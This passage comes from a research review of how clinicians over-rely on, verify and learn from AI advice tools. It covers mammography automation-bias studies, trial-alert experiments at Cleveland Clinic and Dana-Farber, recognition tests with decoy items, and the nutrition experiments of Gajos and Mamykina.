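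Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images, once with AI prompts and once without. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. In another experiment in the same review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers. Knowledge therefore offers some protection, but the very experienced readers rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestions were right.

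Physicians don't follow everything a model tells them, however. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also covers, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. They scored 76% with it and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it would have done much better by copying its answers. Over-reliance and under-reliance may both occur because physicians find it hard to tell good advice from bad.

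Sánchez suggests why suggestions are harder to check in some tasks than in others. A doctor can check a spot that software marks on a scan by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis proposed in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis herself. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits an older idea. In a 2017 review, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera used the term "verification complexity" for how difficult it is to check an automated suggestion. They found that people over-relied on automation even when doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complex to verify. Human-factors researchers had tended to believe this happened only when people were doing several tasks at once. Only six of the 40 studies in the review were in health care.

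Having the software explain its suggestions has had mixed results as a remedy. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. In three studies, explanations did particular harm when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its advice. A citation might have the same effect on a doctor who sees it but doesn't open it.

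Over-reliance in ordinary practice is hard to estimate. Only two of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues took place in real clinics, and 36 concerned diagnosis. But clinicians ask OpenEvidence more about treatment (33.1% of questions) than diagnosis (13.9%), according to *OpenEvidence*. Participants in the experiments also received wrong advice in a quarter to half of cases, far more often than they would from a good tool. This could make them more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, clinicians may be more likely to accept any given error in practice, though they will see fewer errors.

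The experiments measured physicians' decisions while they could see the advice, not what they believed afterwards, so we can only infer how over-reliance affects learning. A doctor who accepts a wrong answer may remember it, and if the patient recovers anyway, nothing will correct her. She also misses practice that would help her catch the next error, which is one way a tool could lead to deskilling.

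### When checking is worth the time

A simple model helps to explain why sensible clinicians skip checks. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a busy clinician checks a suggestion when

**p × d × L > c**

where *p* is the chance, as she sees it, that the suggestion is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* is the loss she would avoid, expressed in minutes of her time, and *c* is the number of minutes the check takes.

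Let *d* be 0.8 and *L* be 60 minutes. If she thinks 5% of suggestions are wrong, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes.

| Perceived chance of error | What checking is worth | 4-minute check | 1-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Done | Done |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | Skipped | Done |
| 2% | 0.96 minutes | Skipped | Skipped |

In the bottom row, the clinician has noticed that the tool has improved and no longer makes even the one-minute check. A more accurate tool can therefore lead people to do less of the checking they learn from.

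A more accurate tool can let more errors through if clinicians stop checking its suggestions. When a check takes one minute and the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the clinician checks and catches four errors in five, so she misses errors in 1% of suggestions. When the tool is wrong 2% of the time, she doesn't check, and all of those errors get through. The better tool doubles the number of errors that reach patients, although it saves her a minute per suggestion. This result depends on the numbers. If a check takes four minutes, she checks neither tool, and the better one cuts errors from 5% to 2%.

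If the model is right, clinicians will also check least where they have most to learn. A doctor working outside her own field may not recognise an error even with the paper open. If *d* falls from 0.8 to 0.3, a check at the 5% error rate is worth only 0.9 minutes. Rules about responsibility will do little to change this, because they raise *L*, which gives doctors more reason to check, but don't help them find the mistake. Sam Ashoo, a physician who writes a newsletter on medical AI, notes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (2026) that the US Federation of State Medical Boards holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI, although research suggests that they often fail to recognise its errors.

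In practice, clinicians rely on habit rather than this calculation, and they judge *p* partly by how confident the writing sounds. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment also don't fit the model easily, since they rated advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI but were just as likely to follow it. Perhaps their doubts weren't strong enough to make an extra check seem worthwhile.

The model also leaves out learning. A check can be useful even when the suggestion is right, because the clinician may use what she reads with later patients. If she valued that learning at half a minute, checking would be worth 1.46 minutes in the bottom row of the table, and she would make the one-minute check. Hospitals and educators who want clinicians to learn have a reason to give them that half-minute, for example as protected time.

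Another approach is to tell clinicians which suggestions are most likely to be wrong. Suppose 2% of all suggestions are wrong, and a warning light flags one suggestion in ten. Of the flagged suggestions, 11% are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Checking a flagged suggestion is then worth over five minutes of the clinician's time, so she makes even the four-minute check. She would catch about 44% of all errors while checking only a tenth of the suggestions.

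*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial of a similar idea. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light derived from the combined judgment of three language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians would be likely to learn much only if they thought about the case, and the scores alone don't show whether a red light led them to do that or just to reject the advice.

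A study at Cambridge Health Alliance, a health system near Boston, could replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. Under its protocol, *OpenEvidence Safety and Comparative Efficacy of Four LLM's in Clinical Practice*, about 20 residents use OpenEvidence for questions that arise in their work. Each resident records a conclusion from the answer, checks it against a standard reference such as UpToDate or PubMed, then records a final conclusion and notes whether the check changed the first one. Experienced physicians rate the first conclusion, and if they rate it poorly, they judge whether the tool was wrong or the resident misread it.

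The share of checks that change a conclusion for the better is a rough estimate of *p* × *d*. The protocol asks residents to aim for at least three questions a week over six months, which would give about 1,560 questions if everyone met that target. That would probably be enough to distinguish the 4% in the middle row of the table from the 1.6% in the bottom row. Cambridge Health Alliance planned to finish the main data collection in April 2026 and the whole study in September, but no results had appeared by early December. The results won't show how often residents check by choice, because everyone in the study has agreed to check every answer.

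### Finding a source and judging it

To check an answer, a clinician has to find the paper, get access to it and locate the relevant passage. Then she has to judge whether the passage supports the answer, how good the study was, and whether its participants resembled her patient.

Finding the references in a model's answer can be slow, and it teaches a doctor something about search engines but little about medicine. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, librarians tried to find references by searching PubMed, Google, Google Scholar and the journals' websites for whatever author names, titles and dates the model had given.

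Designers should therefore make the source passage as quick to find as they can. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* presents a method that splits an answer into single claims and traces each one back to a source text. In *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026) evaluated an interface that lets users click to inspect the source of each sentence in a summary of a patient's record. Suppose a check takes four minutes, three to find the passage and one to judge it. At a 5% error rate, the clinician skips it. If the software takes her straight to the passage, the check takes only one minute, and she does it.

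Clinicians do most of their learning when they judge the evidence, so there is a better case for leaving that step to them. Software is starting to do it too. In July 2026 OpenEvidence launched EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of medical literature in real time using GRADE, a standard framework for assessing evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). A rating could help a doctor who would never have assessed the study herself, and it may teach her that a familiar treatment has weak support. But she may also accept the rating without checking it.

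A reasonable compromise is to automate the judgments that are the same for every reader. For example, a specialist can assess once, for everybody, whether a trial had adequate randomisation. The software could then show who took part in the trial and let the clinician judge whether it applies to a 90-year-old with kidney failure, since she often knows things about the patient that aren't in the record. Trainees are a harder case, because they need practice in assessing studies even if software can do it faster. It may be worth hiding a study's rating from them until they have made their own, as in designs that make people think before they see the answer.

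Even perfect links won't help if the clinician doesn't want to read. The reprints in Indianapolis were available on request in the same building, and nobody asked for one. But reading a whole article might have taken 20 minutes, so this doesn't prove that clinicians would ignore a highlighted paragraph.

### What click logs miss

Click logs both overcount and undercount how often clinicians verify suggestions. They are appealing as a measure because software can record every opened source with very little effort.

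A clinician may open a page without reading it, perhaps because she only wants to confirm that the paper exists or because the phone rings. Recording how long the page stays open helps a little, but ten minutes may mean that she read carefully or that she went to another ward. Researchers can tell the difference by tracking eye movements, but only with small groups.

A doctor may also check a suggestion without clicking on anything. The Indianapolis doctors who objected to the potassium rule had compared it with their own knowledge, but a log of borrowed articles would show only zeros. A doctor can also reread the patient's test results, ask the patient a question, consult a colleague or look in another reference tool. In *Resident resource use in clinical settings*, a survey at one institution, 35 of 39 residents regularly used more than one resource, and the average was 3.5. Most used UpToDate,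 and 23 often consulted OpenEvidence. If one of them doubts an answer from OpenEvidence and looks it up in UpToDate, the OpenEvidence log will not record the check.

Good design makes clicks a less reliable measure of checking. If the software displays the supporting passage directly under the answer, the clinician can read it without clicking, so clicks may fall even as checking rises.

These errors can reverse a comparison between clinics. For example, two clinics might each receive 1,000 answers. In the first, clinicians open sources for 50 answers, read 25 of them properly, and check another 100 answers by other means. In the second, they open sources for 200 answers, read 40 of them properly, and check another 20 by other means. The logged checking rates are 5% and 20%, but the true rates are 12.5% and 6%.

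Logs are more trustworthy in a randomised comparison within one hospital, like the Vanderbilt trial, because clinicians in both groups probably have similar habits that the log doesn't record. To identify those habits, researchers can pick a small random sample of answers and soon afterwards ask the clinician what she checked and what the source said. The second question matters more, since a clinician who opened a paper may still be unable to say what it found.

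## Testing whether notices make clinicians aware of trials and guidelines

Awareness of a trial or guideline should be the easiest thing for clinicians to gain from a tool, because they can get it from one line on the screen without opening a source. Few studies have tested awareness directly. Most count what clinicians did after a notice arrived, on the assumption that those who acted had learned something.

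### Recall, recognition and invented trials

The strictest test is free recall. A researcher asks an oncologist, away from her computer, which trials at her hospital are open to patients with a certain mutation, and counts the ones she names. The question contains no hints, so a correct answer is convincing evidence that she knows about the trial. But free recall misses much of what clinicians know. An oncologist who can't name a trial may still recognize it when a colleague mentions it, and that may be enough to get a patient referred.

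In a recognition test, the researcher shows clinicians a list of trials and asks which ones they have heard of. This picks up fainter awareness, but it also lets people claim knowledge they don't have. *The Over-Claiming Technique* describes a remedy from personality psychology in which researchers make up one item in five. Anyone who claims to know the invented items is probably exaggerating about the real ones too. The method still worked when researchers warned people about the fakes, so they don't need to deceive clinicians.

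The invented items, or decoys, have to be plausible. *Detailed Methods for Study 2*, a supplement to a psychology paper, pairs the real term "Cloud Computing" with the decoy "Randomized Digital Arrays". The researchers searched Google for each decoy to make sure it wasn't real. Anyone inventing trials should also search the trial registries, because there are so many trials that a made-up acronym may well belong to a real one.

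Decoys are especially useful with experts. Bownds (2015) summarises experiments in which people who rated their own financial knowledge highly were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms such as "pre-rated stocks", regardless of how much they knew. A specialist may therefore tick more trials than a generalist partly because she feels she ought to know them.

The simplest correction for this uses two rates. The hit rate is the share of real trials a clinician says she knows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of decoys she says she knows.

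**Corrected recognition = hit rate − false-alarm rate**

*BRAND*, a database of how well people recognise brand names, uses this score. Two invented doctors show how it works:

| | Real trials claimed | Decoys claimed | Corrected recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Dr B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Dr B has the higher score, even though Dr A claims to know more trials. But the score can differ from the share of trials a doctor knows. If Dr A knew six of the real trials and guessed "yes" for half of everything else, she would claim eight real trials and five decoys, as in the table. So she may know 60% of the real trials. The same reasoning (dividing the score by one minus the false-alarm rate) gives about 67% for Dr B. The gap between these estimates is small, which is a good reason for researchers to publish the rates for both real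 trials and decoys, not only the difference between them.

Researchers can test whether a tool makes clinicians aware of trials by choosing at random which real trials each clinician gets notices about. If a clinician recognises 70% of those trials and 50% of the others, the gain is 20 percentage points. Her false-alarm rate affects both percentages, so it cancels out in the difference between them. It may not cancel out when researchers compare clinicians who get notices with clinicians who don't, because frequent notices could make any trial name seem familiar.

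Another difficulty is that asking physicians about a trial makes them aware of it. *From Clinical Trial Awareness to Practice* (Park, Delisle and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 208 North American physicians about SOUND, a trial that supported leaving out a lymph-node biopsy in some women with early breast cancer. Five of the physicians first heard of SOUND from the survey. A before-and-after test therefore needs different physicians or different trials each time.

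### Trial alerts at the Cleveland Clinic

Peter Embi, a physician then at the Cleveland Clinic, told Relias Media that he was missing patients who might have qualified for trials because he wasn't thinking of the trials during visits (*Enrollment doubles with electronic reminder tool*). In 2004 his team built an alert into the clinic's record system for ACCORD, a large diabetes trial. It appeared during a visit if the patient was over 40 with diagnosed diabetes and a haemoglobin A1c above 7.4%. If the patient was interested, the physician could click a button to message the trial's coordinator. The process took less than a minute.

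The clinic had already recruited for ACCORD by ordinary means for 12 months. The team then switched on the alert for four months for 114 physicians, 104 of them general internists and ten of them endocrinologists. *Effect of a clinical trial alert system on physician participation* (2005) gives the results:

| | 12 months before | 4 months with the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians making referrals | 5 | 42 |
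| Referrals per month | 5.7 | 59.5 |
| Physicians whose referrals led to enrolment | 5 | 11 |
| Enrolments per month | 2.9 | 6.0 |

There was no control group, but a tenfold rise in monthly referrals is hard to explain without the alert. Monthly enrolments only doubled. The monthly rates imply about 68 referrals and 35 enrolments in the year before the alert, so roughly half of the referred patients enrolled. In the shorter period with the alert, there were about 238 referrals and 24 enrolments, or one in ten. The internists, who had referred no one before, made 170 of these referrals, and seven of those patients enrolled.

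These figures don't show which physicians already knew about ACCORD, so the team sent all 114 a 15-question survey, reported in *Physicians' perceptions of an electronic health record-based clinical trial alert approach* (Embi, Jain and Harris, 2008). Of the 69 (61%) who replied, about a third (32%) said that before the alert appeared they had not known the trial existed at the clinic, even though the clinic had publicised it through emails, meetings and posted notices.

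About 22 physicians apparently learned of the trial from the alert, while about 47 had already heard of it. Depending on how the other 45 would have answered, the share who hadn't known is between 19% and 59%. Among those who replied, the true figure is probably a little above 32%, because the question came after the alerts had ended, had no decoys, and required physicians to make the awkward admission that they had missed their employer's big trial.

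### Informing and reminding

A notice informs a clinician who didn't know about the trial and reminds one who knew but wasn't thinking of it. Only informing counts as learning. A reminder can help the patient just as much, but it has to appear every time the trial is relevant.

The Cleveland survey suggests that much of the alert's effect came from reminding. Only five physicians had referred anyone in the year before the alert, so at least 42 of the 47 who said they knew about ACCORD had referred nobody in that time. About 36 of the survey respondents made a referral through the alert. At most 22 of these were new to the trial, and at most five had referred patients before. That leaves at least nine physicians who started referring patients to a trial they had already heard of. The alert reminded them of the trial, or perhaps just made referring easier.

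The researchers asked whether physicians appreciated "being reminded", and 77% did. But physicians ignored nearly 90% of the alerts. Their main reason was most often lack of time (37%), followed by knowing that the patient wouldn't qualify (28%). Another 13% mainly felt that they didn't know enough about the trial to discuss it. Of all respondents, 38% wanted more information in the alert, as did half of those who had never used it. For these physicians, knowing that the trial existed may not have been enough to raise it with a patient.

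The difference between informing clinicians of a trial and reminding them about it is clearer when alerts are repeated. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) followed 178 physicians who received alerts about one trial for 36 weeks. Their response rate declined gradually but was still between 30% and 40% at the end, when they almost certainly already knew about the trial. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* reports that the record system displayed 1,191 enrolment alerts to 216 clinicians in the THIRST trial of fluid restriction for heart failure. Each clinician could learn of the trial from an alert only once, so at least 975 of the alerts (82%) were repeats. Clinicians enrolled 23 of the 145 eligible patients. On days when they saw a THIRST alert, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts.

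Researchers could separate the effect of learning about a trial from the effect of being reminded of it by sending one group of clinicians a single notice and showing another group the same notice for every suitable patient. A few weeks later, both groups would take a recognition test. If they recognise the trial equally well but the group with repeated notices refers more patients, the extra referrals come from the reminders.

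### The Dana-Farber trial

A much larger experiment found no effect on enrolment. Mazor, Farhat and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, studied 20,707 patients at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston whose tumours had been genetically sequenced. They randomly assigned two-thirds of the patients to have notices sent to their oncologists. From January 2023 to June 2024, AI models processed each new scan report and estimated whether the cancer was growing and whether the patient would start a new treatment within 30 days. When both seemed likely, the system waited until two to three days after the scan and then emailed the oncologist a list of trials that matched the tumour's genetics.

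For half of the notice group, a research assistant checked the patient's record before each email went out and blocked 23% of the emails, most often because the patient had uncontrolled brain metastases or no measurable disease. These checks made no difference to the results.

| Patients | Outcome | With notices | Without notices | Difference in points (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,707 | Enrolled in a treatment trial | 2.20% | 2.03% | 0.18 (−0.25 to 0.58) |
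| 2,127 whom the AI flagged | Enrolled | 18.05% | 18.50% | −0.45 (−4.01 to 3.02) |
| 2,036 who started a new drug treatment | Consented to a trial | 27.52% | 23.31% | 4.21 (0.22 to 8.11) |
| 2,036 who started a new drug treatment | Enrolled | 22.67% | 20.14% | 2.53 (−1.25 to 6.21) |

Of these differences, only the higher consent rate in the third row is statistically significant. It may well be due to chance, because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting for their number.

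The system sent 2,136 emails to 151 oncologists, but it is uncertain how many they read. Mazor and colleagues report replies to a short survey in the emails, but not how many emails were opened. The oncologists replied to 12% of the emails, and half of them replied at least once, so at least half must have opened one. Nobody opted out, which could mean that the notices were welcome or that they were easy to delete.

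The oncologists were asked in the survey whether the patient's condition made a new treatment reasonable, but not whether they had heard of the listed trials. One more question in the same email would have measured their awareness. Without it, enrolment has to serve as a poor proxy.

A large gain in awareness could produce a small change in enrolment. Suppose 80% of oncologists already knew about the relevant trials and 22.5% of their flagged patients enrolled, while none of the other oncologists' flagged patients did. Enrolment would be 18%, about what the study found. If the emails then raised awareness to 90%, halving the number of oncologists who didn't know, enrolment would rise to 20.25%. That 2.25-point gain is well inside the confidence interval in the table's second row.

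The design also makes learning hard to detect. The researchers randomised patients, not oncologists, so an oncologist would typically have had patients in both groups. If she learned about a trial from an email about one patient, she could later mention it to a patient in the comparison group. The more oncologists learned from the emails, the more similar the two groups would become. The study tested whether a notice about a particular patient helps that patient enrol, which is closer to a test of reminding than of learning.

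Mazor and colleagues thought that many of the oncologists already knew the trials in their own specialties, but that some may not have known about early-phase trials in the institute's separate phase 1 centre. Consultations with that centre were somewhat more common among flagged patients whose oncologists received notices (4.8%, compared with 3.2%). This difference is consistent with oncologists learning about trials from the emails, but it was again compatible with chance.

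### Whether awareness is the main barrier

Yaacov, Levi and Peled (2026), in *From matching to facilitation*, take the Boston result as evidence that lack of information isn't the main reason patients don't enter trials. They run an AI unit at a cancer centre in Jerusalem with more than 120 active trials. In their account, patients can be lost at each of several steps. Someone has to identify an eligible patient, an oncologist has to raise the trial during a visit, the patient has to agree, the logistics have to work, and the patient has to stay in the study. Software that matches patients to trials helps only with the first step.

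The later steps are demanding. Yaacov and colleagues estimate that the consent discussion alone takes 60 to 90 minutes, while clinics allow 15 to 20 minutes per patient. Trials can also require extra blood draws, travel and scans for people who are already ill. Some patients refuse because they fear randomisation or prefer an established treatment. Fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients worldwide enter a trial, and that share has barely changed in 20 years.

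The Cleveland figures fit this argument, since dozens of physicians knew about ACCORD and referred nobody. But the headline overstates the argument. Yaacov and colleagues list the awareness and willingness of the whole clinical team as the most important influence on recruitment, and they propose showing open trials to nurses, coordinators and residents as well as oncologists. They also concede that the Boston trial can't rule out other information bottlenecks. That trial tested emails to specialists at a leading research hospital, where few were likely to be unaware of trials. Community oncologists may be much less familiar with them.

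Patients' accounts don't show whether physicians know about trials. *Patient and Caregiver Reported Barriers to Cancer Clinical Trial Participation* found that not knowing about suitable trials, or how to get into one, was a barrier in 27 studies, about a fifth of those it covered. In 12 studies, patients said their physicians hadn't discussed trials as an option. A physician may not mention a trial because she doesn't know of one, or because she knows of one and thinks it unsuitable, and the patient can't tell which.

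The argument is about enrolment. Notices could still be teaching oncologists which trials exist even if awareness matters little for recruitment, but nobody in Boston tested whether they were.

### Awareness of guidelines and published results

For guidelines, at least, some researchers have asked clinicians whether they were aware of them. Narayanaswami, Gronseth and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Social Media on Dissemination and Implementation*, surveyed US neurology clinicians before and after the American Academy of Neurology published a guideline on alternative medicine in multiple sclerosis. They drew a new sample each time so that respondents would not have learned of the guideline from an earlier survey. One month before publication, 31% of respondents said they were aware of such a guideline.

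Before publication, the guideline worked much like a decoy. Some respondents may have heard that it was coming, but others were presumably mistaken or being agreeable. One month after the academy published it and publicised it by email and in print, awareness had risen by 36 percentage points, to about 67%. Without the earlier survey, the researchers might have credited the campaign with the full 67%. A later social media campaign did not raise awareness further.

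Knowledge of the recommendations rose by only 4 points (95% confidence interval −7 to 15). The researchers judged it by whether respondents thought that ginkgo biloba improves memory in people with multiple sclerosis. This result is weak evidence that the campaign raised awareness without improving knowledge. The researchers grouped "not sure" with disagreement, so the measure didn't separate respondents who had no idea from those who knew that ginkgo doesn't help. Respondents who were aware of the guideline did 24 points better than those who weren't. If awareness had caused that entire gap, the campaign should have raised knowledge by about 9 points (36% of 24), which is also within the confidence interval.

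*Evaluation of the German living guideline* reports a German survey of 626 family doctors about a guideline on the overuse and underuse of care. Half had heard of the guideline but hadn't read it, and 32% had studied it in more detail. Both groups would have answered yes if asked only whether they were aware of it.

A paper with "awareness" in its title may instead measure knowledge. Hagemeister, Schneider and colleagues (2008), in *Inefficacy of different strategies to improve guideline awareness*, scored German physicians as aware of a guideline on high blood pressure if they answered enough questions correctly in a test based on patient cases. The researchers mailed a printed summary to 1,500 physicians and an interactive version to another 1,500, chosen at random, and tested them four to six months later. About 36% passed in each group, up from 24% among the physicians the team had surveyed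 in 2000. But 40% passed in a control group that got neither, so the improvement apparently came from something other than the mailings.

Clinicians may have been learning from each other. Of the physicians Park and colleagues surveyed, 24.5% first heard of the SOUND trial from a colleague, compared with 12.5% from the published results and 2.4% from a specialist organisation's email. If awareness spreads this way, a notice sent to one oncologist may also inform several others, including some in a study's comparison group.

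On average, respondents had first heard of SOUND in 2020, three years before its results were published. Each additional year of awareness was associated with 13% higher odds of already discussing omission of the biopsy with some patients under 70. This doesn't show that awareness caused the discussions, because people who hear about trials early may be keener to change. SOUND's results supported leaving out the biopsy, but Park and colleagues point out that if they hadn't, physicians who acted early because they had heard of the trial could have undertreated patients. A notice about a recruiting trial should therefore make clear that nobody yet knows whether the treatment works.

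### Plan changes at tumour boards

A tumour board is a meeting at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. About one in ten physicians in the SOUND survey first heard of the trial at a tumour board or a similar local meeting. Tumour boards are also a convenient place to test a decision-support tool. In such a test, the board records its plan, looks at the tool's suggestion and the research behind it, and then records a final plan.

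When a plan changes, someone on the board may often have already known about the research behind the tool's suggestion, so the change alone doesn't show that the tool made the board aware of it. Suppose a board changes 12 of 100 plans. In three cases, nobody in the room had heard of the trial behind the suggestion. In five, one member knew about it but hadn't brought it up. In the other four, everybody knew about it but had overlooked that it applied to this patient. All 12 changes may be good for patients, but the trial was new to the whole board in only three cases.

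To measure awareness, researchers have to question each board member privately. Asking about the trial before the board sees the suggestion reveals the answer, but members asked afterwards may convince themselves that they already knew about it. One solution is to hide the trial in a longer list with decoys and show members the list beforehand in a random half of cases. Researchers could then check whether seeing the list changed the board's first plan.

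### When referrals and enrolments are worth counting

A referral is better evidence than an enrolment that a physician knew about a trial. A physician who referred a patient to ACCORD through the alert had at least seen the trial's name, though she may soon have forgotten it. The lack of a referral is very weak evidence that she was unaware of the trial, because she might have known about it but had no time, no suitable patient or no patient willing to take part.

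Guideline adherence is even weaker evidence of awareness, because a clinician can follow a guideline she has never heard of by accepting a default order, or know a guideline well and reject it, as some of the Indianapolis doctors did with the potassium rule. A rise in adherence at Penda Health, the Kenyan clinics that use AI Consult, would therefore be weak evidence that clinicians there knew the guidelines. Printing a reference under the advice makes little difference if nobody reads it, as happened in Indianapolis.

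These counts are more informative when clinicians had few other ways to hear the news. In the 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health sent out alerts with the results of two trials of carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes, before the results appeared in journals. According to The Scientist's *Clinical alerts have an immediate effect on medical practice*, Cary Gross and colleagues at Yale found that the rate of the operation in seven states rose by 3.4% a month in the six months after the first alert. That adds up to about 22%. Gross and colleagues inferred the alert's influence from these rates, but the timing makes it plausible that many physicians had heard the results. It doesn't show that they knew which patients the trials applied to.

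Hospitals should collect data on referrals and enrolments anyway. The data are cheap to collect and cover everyone, and these outcomes matter more to patients than whether a doctor can pick a trial's name from a list. The data are most useful alongside a short test of whether doctors recognise the trial. If a clinic's doctors recognise it but rarely refer anyone, more notices about it are unlikely to help, and the money might be better spent on a coordinator who can take over the consent discussion. If they don't recognise it, a notice is worth trying, and a second test a few months later would show whether they remember the trial.

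## Testing knowledge without the tool after assisted decisions

An oncologist can recognise a trial's name without knowing what it found. To test her knowledge, researchers can have her decide a case that depends on the finding without the tool. One such case can't show that the tool taught her the finding, because she may have known it already. In the basic experiment, she therefore decides one case alone, a related case with the tool's advice, and then a new case alone.

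Under the invented guideline, only patients with weak kidneys need an early potassium test. A doctor plans the follow-up for one such patient without help, for a second while the tool displays its advice, and for a third after the tool is removed. If she orders the early test for the third patient but not for the first, she may have learned the rule in between. The patients have to differ, or she could repeat an answer from memory without understanding it. The first question might also have prompted her to think about potassium, so the experiment needs a comparison in which doctors go through the same steps without the advice.

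### The nutrition experiments

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments of this kind with members of the public. Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on a single nutrition concept, such as avocados being a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each of eight concepts, one before receiving help, one with help and one afterwards. The researchers shuffled the 24 questions, so those on the same concept rarely came together.

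After the first question on a concept, participants learned only whether they were right. For the second question, the researchers assigned each concept at random to one of three conditions. Two of these, used for comparison, had no AI. In "minimal feedback", participants answered and then saw "Correct" or "Not quite". In "explanation feedback", they also saw a one-line explanation, such as the fact about avocados. Earlier work had shown that people learn from such explanations, so the researchers used this condition as a benchmark for good teaching.

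In the remaining condition, participants got advice from a simulated AI system called the "Meal Assistant", in a different form in each experiment. In the first experiment (251 people), they saw a recommended meal and an explanation before choosing. In the second (268 people), they chose first, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could change their answer. In the third (221 people), they saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured.

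Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as "normalized change". If a participant's share of correct answers rises, the formula is

**c = (later score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)**

A rise from 50% to 75% gives 0.5, because the participant gained 25 of the 50 percentage points she could have gained. If the score falls, the drop is divided by the first score instead. The researchers compared scores on the second set of questions with scores on the first to measure the immediate benefit, and scores on the third set with scores on the first to measure learning.

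| Form of advice | Immediate benefit: AI advice | Immediate benefit: minimal feedback | Learning: AI advice | Learning: minimal feedback | Learning: explanation feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.167 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own choice first, then both | 0.391 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.158 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

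All three kinds of advice improved decisions compared with minimal feedback, with effect sizes of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.31 (0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium). Only the explanation without a recommendation produced more learning than minimal feedback, with an effect size of 0.23. People learned about as much from it as from the benchmark.

The scores for minimal feedback are above zero partly because of the formula. Someone who gets 70% right every time and learns nothing would average about 0.08 if she had two concepts in that condition, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the scores themselves. Learning scores for AI advice differed from those for minimal feedback by about 0.02, −0.04 and 0.20 in the three experiments.

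The researchers repeated the third experiment with a new sample, which the paper reports as 300 people in one place and 270 in another. All the significant differences held, with similar effect sizes. Most participants in the first two experiments were unpaid volunteers, while most in the original third experiment were paid online workers. The replication used only volunteers, so payment probably doesn't explain the result. However, participants were not randomly assigned to different forms of advice. Each experiment compared one form with the same two baselines, so comparisons between forms are indirect.

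### Why people may learn more without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people process an explanation deeply only when they need it to reach the answer. Someone who sees "choose the meal on the left" can act on it without considering the reason, while someone who sees only that avocados are fatty has to work out which meal contains avocado. The idea came partly from navigation research. In one study, people who saw only their position on a map found their way as well as people who also got turn-by-turn arrows, and learned more about the area.

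The experiments didn't measure how deeply people processed the information. The researchers inferred it from the learning scores, so those scores can't also confirm this account. Eye tracking or reading times would be a better test. If people read the explanation just as closely with a recommendation as without one, but learned only without the recommendation, that would be evidence against this account.

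Some participants learned well from explanations they didn't need, which also counts against this account. Those in the explanation-feedback condition had already answered and knew whether they were right before they read the reason, yet they learned as much as participants who had only the explanation to guide their answer. Their screen was also very similar to the one in the second experiment, where people chose an answer, then saw the right answer and a reason, but learned nothing measurable.

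Gajos and Mamykina offer several possible reasons for this gap. Participants may have taken an explanation from human experts more seriously than one from an AI, or paid more attention to a verdict on their answer than to optional advice. The second reason seems more likely. People who are told "not quite" want to know why, while advice that might be wrong is easy to accept or ignore without much thought. Clinicians seldom get such a verdict. A doctor may not find out for weeks that her patient did badly, if she finds out at all, and she still can't be sure that her decision was the cause.

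These results also may not apply to medicine because the participants had no special knowledge of nutrition and nothing at stake. The median session in the first experiment took six minutes, and a gain at the end of a session that short may be gone by the next day. Clinicians may also read advice about a patient more carefully than volunteers read advice about food, although clinicians are usually in more of a hurry.

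The Meal Assistant was always correct, although the researchers had told participants that it sometimes made mistakes. Participants could therefore do well by following its advice without checking it. This makes the two negative results more striking, since people learned nothing measurable even from perfect advice. It also makes the positive result less reassuring, because working out an answer from a false explanation might make a person learn the falsehood more thoroughly.

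The gains from explanation alone were also uneven. People who enjoy effortful thinking scored 0.388 for learning, compared with 0.255 for the rest. If a hospital adopted this design, the clinicians who enjoy such thinking might learn the most from it.

### Recommendations that people learned from

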